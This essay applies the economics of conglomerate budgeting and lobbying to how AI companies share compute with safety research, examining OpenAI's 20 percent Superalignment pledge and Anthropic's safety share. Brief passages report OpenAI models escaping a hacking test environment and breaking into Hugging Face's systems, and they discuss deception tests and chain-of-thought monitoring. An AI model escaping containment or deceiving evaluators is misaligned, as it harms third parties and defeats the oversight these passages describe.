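Other critics questioned the conglomerate discount, the finding that diversified companies sell for less than a comparable collection of independent ones. Rajan and colleagues' working paper put the average discount at 9.6 percent, according to NBER. Part of this discount may arise because struggling companies are more likely to diversify. When José Campa and Simi Kedia (2002) adjusted for this, the discount always shrank and sometimes became a premium. Villalonga found a premium when she used census records to identify the independent companies, but the usual discount when she used Compustat's classification. Cláudia Custódio (2012) traced a large part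 of the discount to merger accounting. A company that buys another for cash often raises the recorded value of the acquired assets, which lowers its measured Q.

These findings weaken the case for a conglomerate discount more than the case for corporate socialism. A conglomerate could be worth more than its parts because they share a brand or borrow more cheaply together, and still give its weakest division too much. Judith Chevalier (1999) objected more directly, arguing that conglomerate divisions and independent companies differ in ways researchers cannot observe, so their investment might differ whatever headquarters did. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (1999) replied by following the same divisions before and after a spin-off. As Scharfstein and Stein report, a division's investment was markedly less sensitive to Q while it belonged to a conglomerate. This comparison accounts for permanent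 differences between divisions, but companies choose which divisions to spin off and when, and may choose a moment when the division's situation is about to change.

Maksimovic and Phillips (2002), in *Do conglomerate firms allocate resources inefficiently across industries?*, offer a model in which a diversified company may be worth less per dollar of assets than a specialist even though it makes the best use of its abilities. In the model, companies differ in how well they can run each kind of business, and returns in any one business fall as it grows. A company that is excellent at one business specialises, while one that is fairly good at two runs both. Maksimovic and Phillips tested the model on census data from US factories and found that companies generally expanded the divisions that were productive and faced growing demand, as an efficient headquarters would.

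Maksimovic and Phillips (2013), in *Conglomerate Firms, Internal Capital Markets, and the Theory of the Firm*, conclude that recent work casts strong doubt on the idea that conglomerates destroy value on average. Their own model is part of the debate they review, but they also report results that don't fit it. Conglomerates that later broke up had invested poorly beforehand. Conglomerates also sold or closed small divisions much more aggressively than the divisions' productivity would predict, an inefficiency opposite to corporate socialism.

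Some companies therefore seem to overfund weak divisions, particularly when their managers own little stock, but the tendency appears weaker and less common than the studies of the late 1990s suggested.

### If safety research is the weak division

Investors complain about corporate socialism, the overfunding of weak divisions, because it wastes their money. But if safety research is a weak division, the same habit would give it more compute than would maximise the company's return. Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts this overfunding, so it can't support the claim that competition for resources inside a company must starve safety research.

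A company can give safety research more compute than is best for the company and still give it less than is best for society. In the earlier example of a headquarters choosing between two projects, moving a unit of compute from the strong project to safety research would leave the company worse off by 0.8 and benefit society by 2. Society would gain even if the chief executive made that move only to keep the safety team's leader from resigning.

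If corporate socialism protects a company's safety team, that protection depends on the chief executive being somewhat careless with shareholders' money. Better corporate governance, in the investors' sense, could therefore be bad for safety research. A larger stake for the chief executive raises *s*, which lowers the limit 1 + *b/s* and leaves less room for subsidy. Shareholder pressure to justify each use of chips by its return would have a similar effect.

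Compute is also well suited to this kind of compensation. A chief executive cannot keep chips that the company has already leased for personal use. A research leader may value a month on a large cluster more than a bonus, so the model's *b* may be unusually high for researchers. The chief executive could then satisfy a safety leader with a smaller transfer of compute than an ordinary division manager would want, but would also tolerate a larger gap in returns to make that transfer.

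### When weakness gives no protection

The model assumes that losing a manager always costs the chief executive more than keeping one. In the example, paying 1 to keep the weak division's manager makes sense only if the division would otherwise lose at least 20 in output, since the chief executive's 5 percent share of 20 is 1. A safety leader's resignation may cost much less than that in delayed products or lost customers. It would cost more if colleagues followed, customers lost confidence or regulators started asking questions. Leaders whose work also improves the product have more bargaining power, so the protection may favour the safety research that least needs it. Leaders who would stay under almost any conditions, because they believe the work has to happen at that company, have very little bargaining power.

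Leaders of capability research may also have better offers elsewhere. Scharfstein and Stein consider the possibility that managers of stronger businesses attract outside offers more easily. Their result survives if this advantage is modest, because a satisfied manager ignores the offers, but a large enough advantage reverses it. If the strong division's manager could get an offer worth 12 instead of 3, the chief executive would have to add 2 to the 10 that the job already provides. Where rivals compete hard for the people who build the most powerful models, safety teams could lose compute to capability research instead of being subsidised by it.

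A safety team may not be a division. If it belongs to a larger research department, the head of research decides how much compute it gets, and the chief executive may never negotiate with the team's leader. Scharfstein and Stein think their argument applies at lower levels too, because anyone who controls resources will be inclined to trade them for favours. The safety team's share would then depend on what the head of research needs from it. If the company has spread its safety researchers across product teams, they may have no common leader and no budget to bargain over.

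Amit Seru (2013) compared companies that completed diversifying mergers with companies whose planned mergers fell through for outside reasons, and found that research and development declined after the completed mergers. Maksimovic and Phillips suggest in their 2013 review that the companies left without a merger may have kept innovating to attract another buyer. Even so, Seru's study provides no evidence that a conglomerate's headquarters protects research.

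In Rajan and colleagues' theory, headquarters protects a team only if other teams need its cooperation. A safety team that has to finish its tests before a model goes on sale can delay everyone's revenue, so headquarters has a reason to keep it well supplied. Compute given to secure cooperation would go to this testing, and might do nothing for research on the dangers of models several years away, because the team doing that research cannot delay anything.

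Instead of bargaining with a troublesome division, headquarters can also reorganise it. Maksimovic and Phillips point out in their 2006 survey that a chief executive with enough power could change the division's reporting lines, or give its manager extra tasks that are easy to monitor, leaving less time for lobbying. A conglomerate can also sell the division. An AI company could hardly sell its safety team, but it could disband the team or place it under the head of capability research. Conglomerates that overfunded their small divisions in 1979 had often sold them by 1994, so a generous budget this year does not guarantee that a safety team will exist in a few years.

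## How managers' influence shapes budgets

A chief executive who can disband a safety team can also be persuaded not to, so the team's leader has good reason to spend time trying. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers strengthen their position by polishing their résumés. They can also lobby headquarters directly and control what it learns about their work. Economists call the costs of this lobbying, and of the company's efforts to limit it, influence costs. In their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts also include the bad decisions that follow when lobbying succeeds.

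### Lost time and padded requests

Employees lobby because decisions made after they join can hurt them. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) points out that contracts seldom compensate employees for this, and that they lose something by changing jobs. A researcher who moved to another city to run a two-year study gets no compensation if headquarters takes the chips away halfway through. Lobbying that might prevent this is worth the researcher's time, even if it produces nothing for the company.

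In *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) show that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in a company with several units. They think this helps explain why companies tend to sell units that are doing badly. The extra costs are smaller, or absent, in a company with a single focus. An AI company is fairly focused, but a safety team that expects to be broken up has much the same motive to lobby as a failing division.

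Lobbying also makes the information that headquarters needs less reliable, because the people who know most about a project are usually the ones who want it funded. Suppose every team needs 10 units of compute but most ask for 15. Headquarters learns to cut requests by a third, so an honest team that asks for 10 gets 6.7. Next time, that team asks for 15 too. Headquarters can then learn very little from the requests about who needs compute most.

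Milgrom and Roberts argue that no organisation's headquarters can ignore all lobbying and intervene only when that would help the company, because the authority to make good interventions also allows bad ones, and some people will gain from the bad ones. The headquarters Stein describes creates value by moving money between projects at will, but that freedom also gives managers a reason to lobby it. A company can restrict its own freedom to intervene, but it then loses some good interventions as well.

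### The case for a fixed rule

Economists often model lobbying as a contest in which each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. Suppose two teams compete for 20 units of compute, each unit produces one unit of output in either team, and each leader wants to maximise the team's output minus the effort spent on lobbying. Each leader then does best by spending effort worth 5 units of output. Each team gets 10 units of compute, as it would have under an equal split, but the two leaders have together spent effort worth half the total output on lobbying.

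If news makes compute more productive in one team, that team's leader lobbies harder and wins a larger share, so the allocation improves.

| Output per unit, first team and second team | Total output under discretion | Cost of lobbying | What is left | Output under a fixed equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 and 1 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 40 |
| 5 and 1 | 86.7 | 16.7 | 70 | 60 |

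If the first team's compute is *v* times as productive as the second's, discretion beats the equal split only when

*v*² − 4*v* + 1 > 0,

which for *v* above 1 means a ratio of at least 3.7. Below that, the company would do better with a rule that ignores the news.

The example makes discretion look bad because it assumes that headquarters responds only to pressure. An executive who could see where compute was most productive would not need persuading. So the case for a fixed rule is strongest where results are hard to observe, as they often are in safety research.

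A partial rule keeps some of the flexibility. If headquarters guaranteed each team 8 units and left only 4 open to argument, the loss from lobbying in the first row would fall from 10 to 2. An emergency exception is riskier than it looks, because somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency, and the teams will lobby that person.

Milgrom recommends limiting discretion mainly for decisions that matter a lot to individuals but little to the organisation. Which of two similar teams gets the newer chips may be such a decision, but safety's share of all compute probably isn't. If testers found signs that a model due for release was deceiving them, the company might want to triple safety's compute within days, and a rule fixing safety's share at 5 percent for the year would prevent this. A minimum share would allow the increase and still prevent cuts below the minimum.

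### Who gets unplanned money

*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) tests the effect of managers' power using a multinational's internal accounts for 2002 to 2006. The company had its headquarters in Europe and more than 100,000 employees. The paper compares what each of the company's twenty business units planned to invest with what it actually invested.

The company took most of the year to set its budgets. Unit heads proposed three-year plans in January, then negotiated these and more detailed annual plans until the executive board approved budgets in October or November. Everyone used standard forms, and headquarters staff checked the plans. But a unit had to apply again during the year before making a large investment. The board decided these applications faster and on looser criteria, including the reputation of the unit's head.

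In 83 percent of cases, units invested less than their budgets allowed. Glaser and colleagues interpret this as padding, which would let a unit spend more without exceeding its plan if extra money became available.

In six quarters, headquarters sold stakes it held in other companies, bringing in an average windfall of €938 million per quarter. The units had not budgeted for this money, and headquarters alone had decided to sell. Only 19 percent of the money was invested inside the company, but this raised the units' investment by about 41 percent in an average windfall quarter.

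The researchers measured managers' power with six indices, two of which combined others. One index covered a manager's years at the company, years in powerful posts, and months spent in the same unit as someone who later joined the executive board. Another counted what the manager had in common with the chief executive, such as a native language or a university. The rest came from a survey that asked, for example, whether managers lunched with the head of their division or regularly stopped by headquarters to say hello.

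After an average windfall, a unit raised its investment by 2 percent if its manager was at the 25th percentile on the career index, and by 39 percent if the manager was at the 75th. The other indices gave similar or larger gaps. In the ordinary annual budget, Glaser and colleagues detected no link between a manager's power and planned investment, which they attribute to the formal procedure.

Sales in powerful managers' units grew no faster than in other units, which is evidence against the explanation that these managers simply had better projects. The version of *Opening the black box* published in 2013 adds that powerful managers overinvested and that their units later performed worse and were less productive.

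The study covers one company with 43 unit heads over the period, only 20 of whom answered the survey. With so few managers, it could have missed a modest effect of power on annual budgets. The finding about windfalls is firmer because it also appears in the indices that don't depend on the survey.

Neither windfalls nor managers' power had a detectable effect on research and development spending. Glaser and colleagues point out that most of this money pays scientists and engineers, whom a company can't hire at short notice, and that many companies set it as a fixed fraction of sales. Safety research may not have the same protection in an AI company, because compute is easier to move than staff. Headquarters can give its existing researchers more chips on the day a new data centre opens. In this respect, an AI company's research compute resembles the conglomerate's capital spending more than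 its research budget.

The researchers suggest that companies write rules in advance for dividing unexpected money. An AI company similarly gets unexpected compute when a data centre opens early or customers use less capacity than forecast. If it planned to give its safety team 5 percent of its compute, it could promise the team 5 percent of any extra too. Without that promise, a team that received its planned 5 units out of 100 would have only 3.6 percent of the total if another 40 units arrived and all went to other teams.

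### When connections help

A manager's social ties to the chief executive can affect a division's budget more than the manager's formal rank. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, studied division managers at large US companies in the S&P 500. Divisions whose managers had a social connection to the chief executive through a previous employer, a university or a nonprofit organisation received 9.2 percent more capital than otherwise similar divisions, or about $5.3 million more a year. Seniority and a seat on the board made no significant difference.

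Connected managers may also be more capable, or chief executives may appoint them to divisions that already receive more capital. To separate these explanations, Duchin and Sosyura studied changes of chief executive in which a division kept its manager, but the manager could gain or lose a connection to the chief executive. Changes in connections still affected how much capital the division received, and this effect was about twice as large as the effect of appointments.

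In an earlier draft, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) offered two main explanations for the extra money that went to managers with connections to the chief executive. Chief executives may be doing favours for friends, or they may invest more where they trust what the manager tells them. The explanations differ on whether the company benefits, and the evidence supports each in different companies. Connections were associated with less efficient investment and lower company value where governance was weak, for instance because managers owned little stock, but with better investment and higher value where information was scarce.

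The second result is less direct than the first because the draft measured scarce information by how few analysts followed a company and how much their earnings forecasts varied or missed. A company's headquarters can understand its divisions well even when outside analysts don't.

If the result does carry over, a trusted safety leader at an AI company might convince the chief executive in one conversation that an unfinished study matters, even if the chief executive could not be convinced by any report. But a budget won this way depends on their relationship and may not last if the chief executive leaves.

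Connections protect managers' jobs as well as their budgets. Pierce and co-authors report in *Protecting Your Friends* that division managers connected to the chief executive are less likely to leave and more likely to be promoted. They keep their jobs when their divisions perform badly, though they show no special ability to turn those divisions around. The protection is stronger in peripheral businesses, perhaps partly because headquarters needs someone there it can believe.

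### Research that is hard to judge

Headquarters can check a sales forecast within a year, but a research leader can describe a failing project as promising for much longer, and may do so because the team could lose its funding if the report were honest. Executives who know this may refuse to fund novel projects, including good ones. Seru (2014) argues in *Firm Boundaries Matter* that this is why companies that move money freely between divisions can end up with mediocre research.

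He compared completed mergers with failed ones, the method that Maksimovic and Phillips questioned. He measured novelty by how often later patent applications cited a company's patents. After a diversifying merger, the novelty of the acquired company's research fell by about 60 percent relative to companies whose mergers had failed. The fall was larger when the buyer already had an active internal capital market. Inventors left at similar rates in both groups, so departures can't explain much of the fall. Instead, the average inventor's work at the acquired companies had less than half its previous impact.

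Seru found no similar gap after mergers within a single line of business. He argues that one should have appeared there too if the companies left without a buyer had kept innovating only to attract another.

Koh, Wang and You (2020) also found that acquired companies become less innovative. But conglomerates as a whole got more innovation from their research than single-business companies did, while spending less on it. The advantage was greater where divisions used closely related technologies or senior executives coordinated the research. Both conditions probably hold at an AI company, so a loss as large as 60 percent would be surprising.

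Some companies seem to recognise the problem. Seru found that buyers in diversifying mergers later formed more alliances and joint ventures, which place research partly outside headquarters' control. In the journal version, he adds that conglomerates with more novel research tend to decentralise their research budgets. As with a fixed rule, headquarters gives up some of its power to reallocate in exchange for better research.

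Safety research can be even harder to judge than the research behind a patent. Suppose a team looks for signs of deception in a model and finds none. The model may not be deceptive, or the method may be too weak to detect deception. Headquarters can't easily tell which, and the team may not know either. If alarming findings bring in more compute, the team has a reason to overstate them. The product team has a reason to downplay them, because they could delay its launch. An executive who distrusts both teams may fall back on what is easy to measure, such as revenue or test scores, and fund the work that improves it.

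### Signs inside an AI company

These findings suggest that one sign of a leader's influence in an AI company is a change in their team's compute after they leave, if the team's projects stay the same. But leaders can lose influence long before they leave, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI. Looking at changes of chief executive or head of research avoids part of this problem. If a safety leader with the same projects soon has much less compute under the new executive, the leader's relationship with the previous one probably mattered.

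Refused requests between budget rounds are another sign, because the conglomerate's powerful managers gained their advantage outside the annual plan. A safety team may receive all the compute in its plan and still get none of the new chips that arrive later. Refusals mean little on their own, since a team that pads its requests will be refused more often. It would be more informative to compare requests of similar size and urgency from different teams, and to check whether the approvals went to leaders with close ties to the decision-maker.

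A fixed share for safety creates a different temptation, to relabel other work as safety. Suppose a company uses 5 of its 100 units of compute for safety and promises 10. It could move a 5-unit project on following instructions into the safety department and keep the promise without changing what any researcher does. The project's leader might welcome the move because it would protect the project's compute. Managers would then lobby over what counts as safety rather than how much compute it gets. An outsider could look for a reported safety share that jumps while the company's overall list of projects stays much the same, or for teams that change departments shortly before the company publishes its figures.

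## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In *Introducing Superalignment*, dated 5 July 2023, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend. In 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it was keeping that promise, which raised the question of what a company may count as safety work.

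A new team called Superalignment would lead the work, headed by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". To check their methods, they would use AI models to help evaluate other models, search automatically for bad behaviour, and train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them. If the early work succeeded, the team would then need much more compute.

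### From the announcement to the end of the team

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune magazine, reports that the team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget rounds could request "flex" compute. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its total allocation never came close to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, yet executives routinely refused its flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

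In December 2023, the team released a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman the news. After the staff rebelled, Altman got his job back and Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee until May 2024, but Kahn's sources said that he never returned to work and had no further part in running the team.

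Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the crisis. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its allocation. Another source disagreed about the timing, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

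### How strong the evidence is

Leike's posts are the best evidence of a shortage, because he led the team and wrote under his own name, but they cover only "the past few months" and give no figure. The account of the quarterly budget and the refused requests comes from Kahn's anonymous sources. They had an ordinary reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman later said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

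Two years later, an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in the New Yorker provided a figure for the team's share. Tech Brew summarises their finding as about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. According to the extracts in thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI #16*, the range came from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, and the detail about old hardware came from one of the team's researchers. Team members believed OpenAI was saving its better chips for profitable work, which the company disputes. Leike reportedly complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

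Some of the New Yorker's four sources may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two investigations can't be counted as having ten independent sources. Team members would also know more about their own refused requests than about OpenAI's total compute. The estimate of 1 to 2 percent could easily be off by a factor of two, but it seems very unlikely that the true figure was 20 percent.

### What OpenAI promised

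A pledge to spend a share of compute must specify at least six things before anyone can check it. OpenAI specified four, and all four were open to dispute.

| Part | OpenAI's wording in July 2023 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | "20%" | Whether this meant a fifth every year or a fifth in total |
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date" | Whether chips on order counted |
| Period | "the next four years" | How much would arrive in each year |
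| Recipient | "superintelligence alignment" | How much of it the new team would get |
| Measurement | None | Who would count, and in what unit |
| Remedy | None | What would happen if OpenAI fell short |

Many readers misunderstood what the 20 percent was a share of. A 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post referred to compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, later described the pledge as giving the team 20 percent of the company's computing resources. Leike had encouraged this reading by writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

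The missing unit of measurement matters because chips differ in speed. Suppose a company has 100 chips, half of them old, and each new chip does three times as much work per hour as an old one. A team with two old chips has 2 percent of the company's chip-hours but only 1 percent of its computing operations. OpenAI could have reported either number. The complaint about old hardware is also hard to press under the terms of the pledge, since compute secured by July 2023 would be old by 2027 anyway.

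The team could not have sued OpenAI for the compute it was promised, and the announcement named nobody outside the company to check whether the pledge was kept.

### How the pledge shrinks

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose that OpenAI's total compute triples each year, and call its July 2023 total 100 units. If the team gets *p* units in year *n*, its share of all compute at the start of that year is

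*p* ÷ 3ⁿ⁻¹ percent.

| Start of year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI could therefore have fully kept the most generous version of the pledge, 20 units a year, and still have been giving this research less than 1 percent of its compute by July 2026. If growth is smooth, 20 units a year is 1.1 percent of all the compute the company uses over the four years, and 5 units a year is 0.3 percent. Many readers thought OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its compute as it grew, which would be 18 times as much as the most generous version.

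The assumption of tripling is reasonable because OpenAI's cloud bill more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, and a dollar generally buys more computing each year. The New Yorker put the pledge's value at potentially more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, which would have been 3.7 percent of OpenAI's cloud bill in 2024 and 1.5 percent in 2025.

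The growth in total compute also gave OpenAI a strong reason to delay. Compute that made up 1 percent of its total in July 2023 would make up about 0.04 percent three years later, so with each year of waiting, OpenAI could keep the promise with a much smaller share of its compute. Waiting would badly hamper the researchers if they needed to study the newest models, because those models would by then take far more compute to train and run.

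On the same assumption, the team would have averaged about 12 percent of OpenAI's compute over the ten months it existed if it had received 20 units a year, and about 3 percent if it had received 5. The reported 1 to 2 percent is less than either, but more than the 0.6 percent the team would have averaged if OpenAI had planned to provide 1 unit a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

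The announcement doesn't rule out such a late schedule, and there was a scientific case for it, since the automated researcher would need most of its compute after the team had built it. The four years end in July 2027. If OpenAI had provided no compute by December 2026, it could still deliver all of the 5-units-a-year version with about 0.6 percent of its compute over the remaining seven months.

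It is hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the literal terms of its pledge by May 2024. But if the reporting is accurate, it had broken the pledge as its own researchers and most readers understood it. Refusing the team's requests without saying when the compute would arrive also gives little reason to think OpenAI planned to provide it later.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they were grateful to him and that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach that would emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical work about future ones.

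The senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment of 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" and, if so, what steps it was taking (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed in a letter that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He said the promise covered at least 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that the company had always intended it for safety efforts across the company instead of a single team. Altman repeated the promise on 1 August in a post reproduced by NDTV, but wrote only of "at least 20% of the computing resources". Taken literally, that is a much larger promise,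 because it isn't limited to compute secured by July 2023.

OpenAI was right that it had not promised all the compute to one team. In the 2023 announcement, it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute to superintelligence alignment. It described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models safer and to prevent misuse, bias and disinformation. In 2024, however, OpenAI described the pledge as covering safety in general, which would seem to include those existing efforts.

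Redescribing a promise can make it look kept as effectively as relabelling projects can. Suppose a company promises 20 of its 100 units of compute to superintelligence alignment, but uses 3 for that and 17 for the safety of its current products. It is 17 units short, but would have kept its promise if the promise were redescribed as 20 units for safety in general. The senators had made this redescription easier by asking about AI safety research in general.

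### The case for spreading safety staff across research

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, has since argued this more fully in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was key to building the first AI assistants. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This monitoring became possible only because capability researchers had built models that reason this way.

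Putting safety researchers on the team that trains a model could also produce more safety research from less compute. If a training run already uses 100 units of compute, those researchers might add useful tests for 2 more. A separate team might have to repeat much of the run to study the same process. If integration does save compute this way, a falling share of compute for safety would be a misleading sign of neglect.

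But both of Pachocki's examples also made AI more useful or grew out of work that did, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fund them without any pledge. Safety research that does little to make AI more useful lacks that commercial support, and a head of research under pressure to finish a model may cut it first. OpenAI founded Superalignment in 2023 because it expected human feedback to fail once models became too capable for people to supervise. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

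Integrating safety work with other research also makes a pledge nearly impossible to audit. If one training run makes a model both more capable and more honest, how much of its compute counts as safety research is a matter of judgment. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company could report a safety share of 2 percent or 20 percent depending on how it counted the safety-adjacent projects.

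### Safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since it disbanded Superalignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024 only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, remained. If his count is roughly right, the number of people asking for compute for this research had nearly halved, so the research could have used less compute even if executives had approved every request.

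In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its mission alignment team (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The company had described the team's purpose as keeping its systems safe, trustworthy and consistent with human values. The team's members moved to other roles, and its leader became "chief futurist".

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Such a leader can move chips to or from safety work without asking another department.

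The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that both sides agree on the new structure, in which senior staff in existing teams have separate responsibility for areas such as biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether this is still a team, which does not directly concern how much compute the work receives.

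### The 20 percent figure of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It moved safety and alignment jobs to more secure systems first, while many other research jobs waited. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also reported a shift of resources towards safety.

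OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would use about 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. The figure matches the 2023 pledge only by coincidence. If the monitored inference used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring it would use 2 percent of the total. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI did not say how much inference it monitors and will not bill customers for the monitoring.

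Monitoring is mostly part of operating powerful models safely, and only partly research. But it would appear to count toward the pledge as OpenAI described it in 2024, because it is a safety effort somewhere in the company. If OpenAI's total compute has tripled each year, a fifth of its July 2023 compute was about 0.7 percent of the total by July 2026. Monitoring alone would use that 0.7 percent if the inference being monitored used 3.7 percent of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI could then keep the pledge without funding any research on superintelligence.

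OpenAI writes that it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but neither its August statement nor Pachocki's essay in September gives the share of compute that goes to it. In November 2026 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, another outline of its approach, organised around secure test environments, alignment tests, monitoring and protection against misuse. These safeguards mostly concern models that OpenAI is already building or using, as Altman and Brockman said in 2024 that its safety work would.

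### Which theory fits the case

Sutskever's loss of influence within the company in November 2023 does not seem to fully explain the team's shortage of compute. Five sources said that the team's access got worse afterward, but all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, and one dated the shortage to the beginning. If Murati did call the pledge unrealistic from the outset, the team was short of compute even while Sutskever was chief scientist and sat on the board.

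Winner-picking explains that early shortage more easily. OpenAI had the most to lose by giving up a fifth of its compute in the first year, when products and new models could use the same chips and the team's work brought in no revenue. Winner-picking would also explain the team's reported use of the oldest hardware, if the best chips went to more profitable work. Sutskever's loss of influence could then have reduced the team's small allocation further. The team's allocation for each quarter would show how much each factor mattered. A fall from 4 percent to 1 percent after November would suggest that his loss of influence mattered more, while a steady 1.5 percent would suggest that winner-picking did.

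The refused flex requests support neither theory by themselves, because Kahn does not report how often executives refused other teams.

The theory of corporate socialism predicts that headquarters would have protected the team, so it doesn't explain the budget, but it explains the pledge better. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a chief executive uses capital to keep managers of weak divisions from leaving, and Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". But OpenAI mostly offered a promise, which costs less than providing chips for as long as the researchers believe it. Leike stayed for ten months after the pledge.

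The events of 2026 also fit winner-picking, which predicts that safety will gain resources when a scandal makes it more valuable to the company. After its models attacked another business, OpenAI faced harm to its reputation and operations, and it spent money on monitoring and security even though this considerably delayed its research. If winner-picking explains that decision, work on problems that have not yet embarrassed the company should have gained much less, and some of the new spending should fade unless another incident or a regulator gives the company reason to continue it.

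## Anthropic's safety share and its single pool of compute

OpenAI's recent statements on safety omit the share of its compute that goes to alignment research. Anthropic gave a comparable figure on 17 September 2026, estimating that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. The estimate covers only that week and does not commit Anthropic to any share in later ones.

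In the securities filing for its stock market listing, which Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that the units are interchangeable. The company allocates the pool among research, model development, customers and its own internal use, and does not list safety research separately.

### How Anthropic counted

The 6 percent estimate appeared in Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development, alongside figures on how much of its research AI does and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can check a log of chip use more easily than a general statement of commitment to safety.

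Anthropic defined its safety share narrowly. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. The share would presumably include a study of whether a model would deceive its developers, but not training a model to follow instructions more reliably, because that also makes the model more useful.

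Anthropic therefore counted mainly projects whose spillover, *k*, is close to zero. A winner-picking headquarters has the least commercial reason to fund those projects, so the 6 percent is more informative than a broader figure, which could have been large but mostly product development.

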